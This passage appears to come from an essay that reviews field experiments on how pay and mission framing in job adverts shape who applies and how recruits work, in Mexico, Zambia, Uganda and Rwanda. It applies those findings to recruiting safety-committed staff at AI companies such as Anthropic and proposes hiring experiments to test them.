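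The first person to object can have a large effect on whether others do. In another of the Italian experiments, the student sat with two accomplices of the researchers, who said openly that the request was wrong and refused to write the advertisement. The share of real students who refused rose from 21% to 76%. When the psychologist only mentioned that an earlier student had refused, the share was 26%, and the difference from 21% could easily be chance. Some of the 76% refused because the other two had, and one admitted that they would otherwise have written the advertisement. If a company screens out people who disagree with it, many of the colleagues who would have followed them in objecting may therefore stay quiet too.

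## Field experiments on pay and mission: who applies and how they work

The pay on offer affects who applies for a job. Economists have varied what job advertisements promise to test whether better pay attracts people who care less about the mission. It did in Uganda, and the evidence from Mexico was mixed. In Zambia, the advertisement that stressed careers brought in better workers.

### Why a mission can replace part of the pay

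*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models an employer who wants a project to succeed but can't observe the worker's effort. That effort, e, equals the probability of success and lowers the worker's payoff by e²/2. If the project succeeds, the employer gains π and pays the worker a bonus, b. The worker may also value success for its own sake, by an amount θ.

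The worker gains b + θ from success, so the worker chooses effort e = b + θ. Before paying any fixed wage, the employer expects to earn (π − b)(b + θ), which is highest when b = (π − θ)/2. If the worker values success more than the employer does (θ > π), the employer's best bonus is zero.

In this example, success is worth $600,000 to the employer, and all amounts are counted in millions of dollars. The last row of the table adds a rival whose job would be worth $125,000 to the worker after the cost of effort.

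| Worker | Bonus | Chance of success | Employer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't care about the mission | $300,000 | 30% | $90,000 |
| Values success at $200,000 | $200,000 | 40% | $160,000 |
| Values success at $200,000 and has a rival offer | $300,000 | 50% | $150,000 |

The committed worker does more for a smaller bonus, until the rival forces the employer to pay more. Even then the employer saves money, because a worker who didn't care about the mission would need a $500,000 bonus to turn the rival down. High pay at Anthropic is therefore poor evidence that its staff lack commitment, since it may only show that Meta and OpenAI also pay well.

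Besley and Ghatak add that committed staff lose motivation if their employer drifts from its mission, which is a reason to have trustees who protect the mission. On this view, Anthropic's trust could help the company recruit.

However, the employer in the model knows which workers are committed, but an AI company has to guess. The model also assumes that effort serves the mission, but a researcher who loves building powerful AI systems might work hard for modest pay and still be very unlikely to want a delay.

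### Higher wages in Mexico and better careers in Zambia

In 2011 the Mexican government was hiring 350 people to find out what public services its poorest municipalities lacked. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) reports that the government advertised the job at 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) in 65 randomly chosen places and at 3,750 pesos in 41 others. In all, 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam.

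The higher wage attracted more capable people. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs, and they scored half a point higher on a 12-point reasoning test. They also scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about motivation for public service, by roughly 0.09 standard deviations.

But they were almost ten percentage points less likely to have done charity work in the past year, though about as likely to have volunteered. More of them already had jobs, which may explain part of the gap in charity work. The experiment followed applicants only as far as accepting the job, so it doesn't show how well they worked.

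*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that varied the career prospects in a job advertisement rather than the wage. Zambia's government was recruiting two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. Posters in half of the 48 districts advertised a route to jobs such as nurse or clinical officer, while those in the other half advertised a chance to serve the community. All the recruits trained together for a year and learned about the same career opportunities, so any later difference in their work should come from who had applied.

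The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results than the community posters did. These applicants scored slightly lower on prosocial motivation, the wish to help others (2.34 against 2.51), but the difference could be due to chance. Among the people hired, the average was 2.55 in both groups. Hiring at random would typically have given an average of 2.46 with the career posters and 2.54 with the community posters.

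The gap disappeared because local panels mostly chose applicants with strong exam results, and the best of these were equally prosocial whichever poster they had seen. Ashraf and colleagues argue that talented people, who could earn more elsewhere, will apply for a community health job only if they care about the work.

Over 18 months, recruits from the career districts averaged 413 household visits each, compared with 319 for the other recruits. The share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower in the communities that the career-district recruits served. The traits that best predicted performance explained only 44% of the difference in visits, so an advertisement can evidently change a workforce in ways that tests and questionnaires don't capture.

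### What an earnings figure did in Uganda

Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, tested three descriptions of earnings while BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting part-time health promoters in rural Uganda. The promoters visit households to give free advice and checks, and earn money by selling products such as soap and painkillers. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, one leaflet advertised monthly earnings of up to 200,000 shillings (about $59), another up to 30,000, and a third at least 7,000. All three figures came from existing promoters' earnings, and the job was the same.

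The experiment covered 4,863 women. The highest pay figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest, but it put off women who had volunteered in health care. In a separate experiment, 47% of women who saw the highest figure thought the job put earning money ahead of social goals, compared with 40% of those who saw the lowest.

Deserranno, in *Does higher pay attract better applicants*, also describes measuring the women's motives by asking them to donate real money privately to a public health charity. Recruits who had seen the higher pay figures were less likely to give a lot and more likely to give nothing, and they visited fewer households. Those who had seen the highest figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years than those who had seen the lowest.

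Some of them may have quit because they were disappointed with their earnings. A woman who joined after reading "up to 200,000" and then earned 20,000 had a good reason to leave, whatever her motives. Ashraf and colleagues attribute the same 14-point gap to women earning less than they expected. The donations are better evidence that the leaflets attracted different people.

### Why the results differ

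Applicants learned different things about the job from each offer. Both BRAC and the position were new to the Ugandan villages, so women had to judge the job partly by the pay, and a large figure suggested a sales job. In Zambia, the chance to become a nurse could appeal both to ambitious people and to people who wanted to help more patients.

Hiring also differed between Zambia and Uganda. In Zambia, a panel interviewed nearly five candidates for each place, so it could choose people who were both able and prosocial. In Uganda, a recruiter picked one woman from two or three applicants and could not choose the committed women who had not applied.

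The experiments' findings may differ mainly because they measured motivation differently. The two that found little or no loss of prosocial motivation relied mainly on what applicants wrote about themselves. In Uganda, where the women could give away real money, the loss was clear. Mexico's results show the same contrast within one group of applicants, who expressed more public spirit on the questionnaire but reported less charity work. Two cases are not conclusive, but they are a reason to distrust surveys of motivation.

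*Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with Rwandan teachers that separated a contract's effect on who applies from its effect on how hard they work. The researchers randomly assigned local job markets to offer either fixed wages or performance pay. After the teachers had taken up their posts, a surprise second draw decided which contract each school would actually use. By the second year, performance pay had raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations through teachers' extra effort, and by 0.20 in total when the effect on who applied was included. There was no sign that performance pay had attracted worse teachers.

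In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues also found that financial incentives helped in Sierra Leone, with little loss of other motivation. But they reported "no good news" from changing recruitment.

### Whether people accept less pay for a mission

If committed workers need less pay, an employer that advertises its good works should be able to hire for less. The Mexican experiment offers only indirect evidence, and it doesn't support the idea. Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that applicants with more motivation for public service were more willing to take the job at the same wage. But the motivation scores came from a questionnaire, and people who thought the pay too low may never have applied.

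Earlier results had suggested that an employer's charitable donations can raise workers' effort, sometimes more than money does. In *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, Cassar and Meier found that donations used to motivate staff can do harm if workers think the employer is making them for profit. Workers could be similarly suspicious of a safety message from a company worth over a trillion dollars.

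### How far this reaches engineers with millions in shares

The pay differences in these experiments were tiny compared with a large share grant at an AI company. In Mexico, the higher wage was about $125 a month above the lower one, while a $2 million share grant spread over four years is worth about $42,000 a month. Nobody knows whether the effect of pay on applicants keeps growing at sums that large, levels off, or reverses once people feel rich enough to follow their principles.

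The reassuring result from Zambia probably doesn't carry over to Anthropic, because it depends on talented people giving something up when they apply. If Anthropic pays as much as its rivals or more, a talented engineer who doesn't care about safety gives up nothing by applying. Choosing the most able applicants would then no longer favour those committed to safety. Anthropic could change this only by paying clearly less than the best alternative, and it would then lose some people it wanted.

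The Uganda experiment may also be a poor guide, because engineers know far more about Anthropic than the village women knew about BRAC. One advertisement would hardly change their view of the company. But months of newspaper stories about staff becoming millionaires, which Anthropic can't withdraw, could have the same effect as the leaflet with the largest figure.

More household visits also directly served the health workers' mission. At an AI company, harder work usually produces a stronger model sooner, which may or may not serve the mission. None of these experiments tested whether well-paid recruits would object to a manager's decision or accept a loss to prevent harm.

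### What an AI company could test

The cheapest test would be to randomise job advertisements. A company could stress shares and career growth in some cities and the mission in others, with identical jobs and pay, then compare who applied, whom it hired and how those hires behaved later. If 60% of applicants passed some test of commitment under one advertisement and 50% under the other, the company would need about 390 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large AI company could easily find that many, but finding a good test of commitment would be harder. A private donation of real money would probably be a better test than a questionnaire.

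Varying the offer would be more informative. The company could offer some candidates $1 million in shares and others $2 million, then raise everyone who accepted to $2 million. As in Rwanda, this would separate the offer's effect on who joins from the effect of holding the shares. It would also avoid the disappointment that complicates the Ugandan result, because the only unexpected change would be an increase.

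But the company would lose good candidates who turned down $1 million and would have taken $2 million. Word would also spread quickly, so the test might work only once. Anthropic, which does not negotiate offers, might find even a temporary difference in pay unfair.

Letting recruits choose how they are paid would avoid that problem. A recruit with a $2 million grant could keep it all in shares, or swap $800,000 of it for cash or for an immediate donation to a charity of their choice. If the share price fell 20%, a recruit who kept all the shares would lose $400,000, and one who made either swap would lose $240,000. If 1,000 recruits swapped, the company would pay out $800 million, well under 1% of the cash Anthropic had after its flotation.

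An employee might choose cash only out of prudence, but would still have less to lose from a delay. Choosing the donation would cost the employee $800,000. Like the pledge that Anthropic's recruiter suggested to Ivan Vendrov, that choice would be better evidence of how greedy the employee is than of how willing they are to delay a model.

The company should offer the choice only after hiring and hide individual answers from managers, because ambitious recruits might otherwise donate to impress their bosses. It should also not advertise the donations, since staff who suspected they were made for publicity might react as badly as the workers Cassar and Meier describe.
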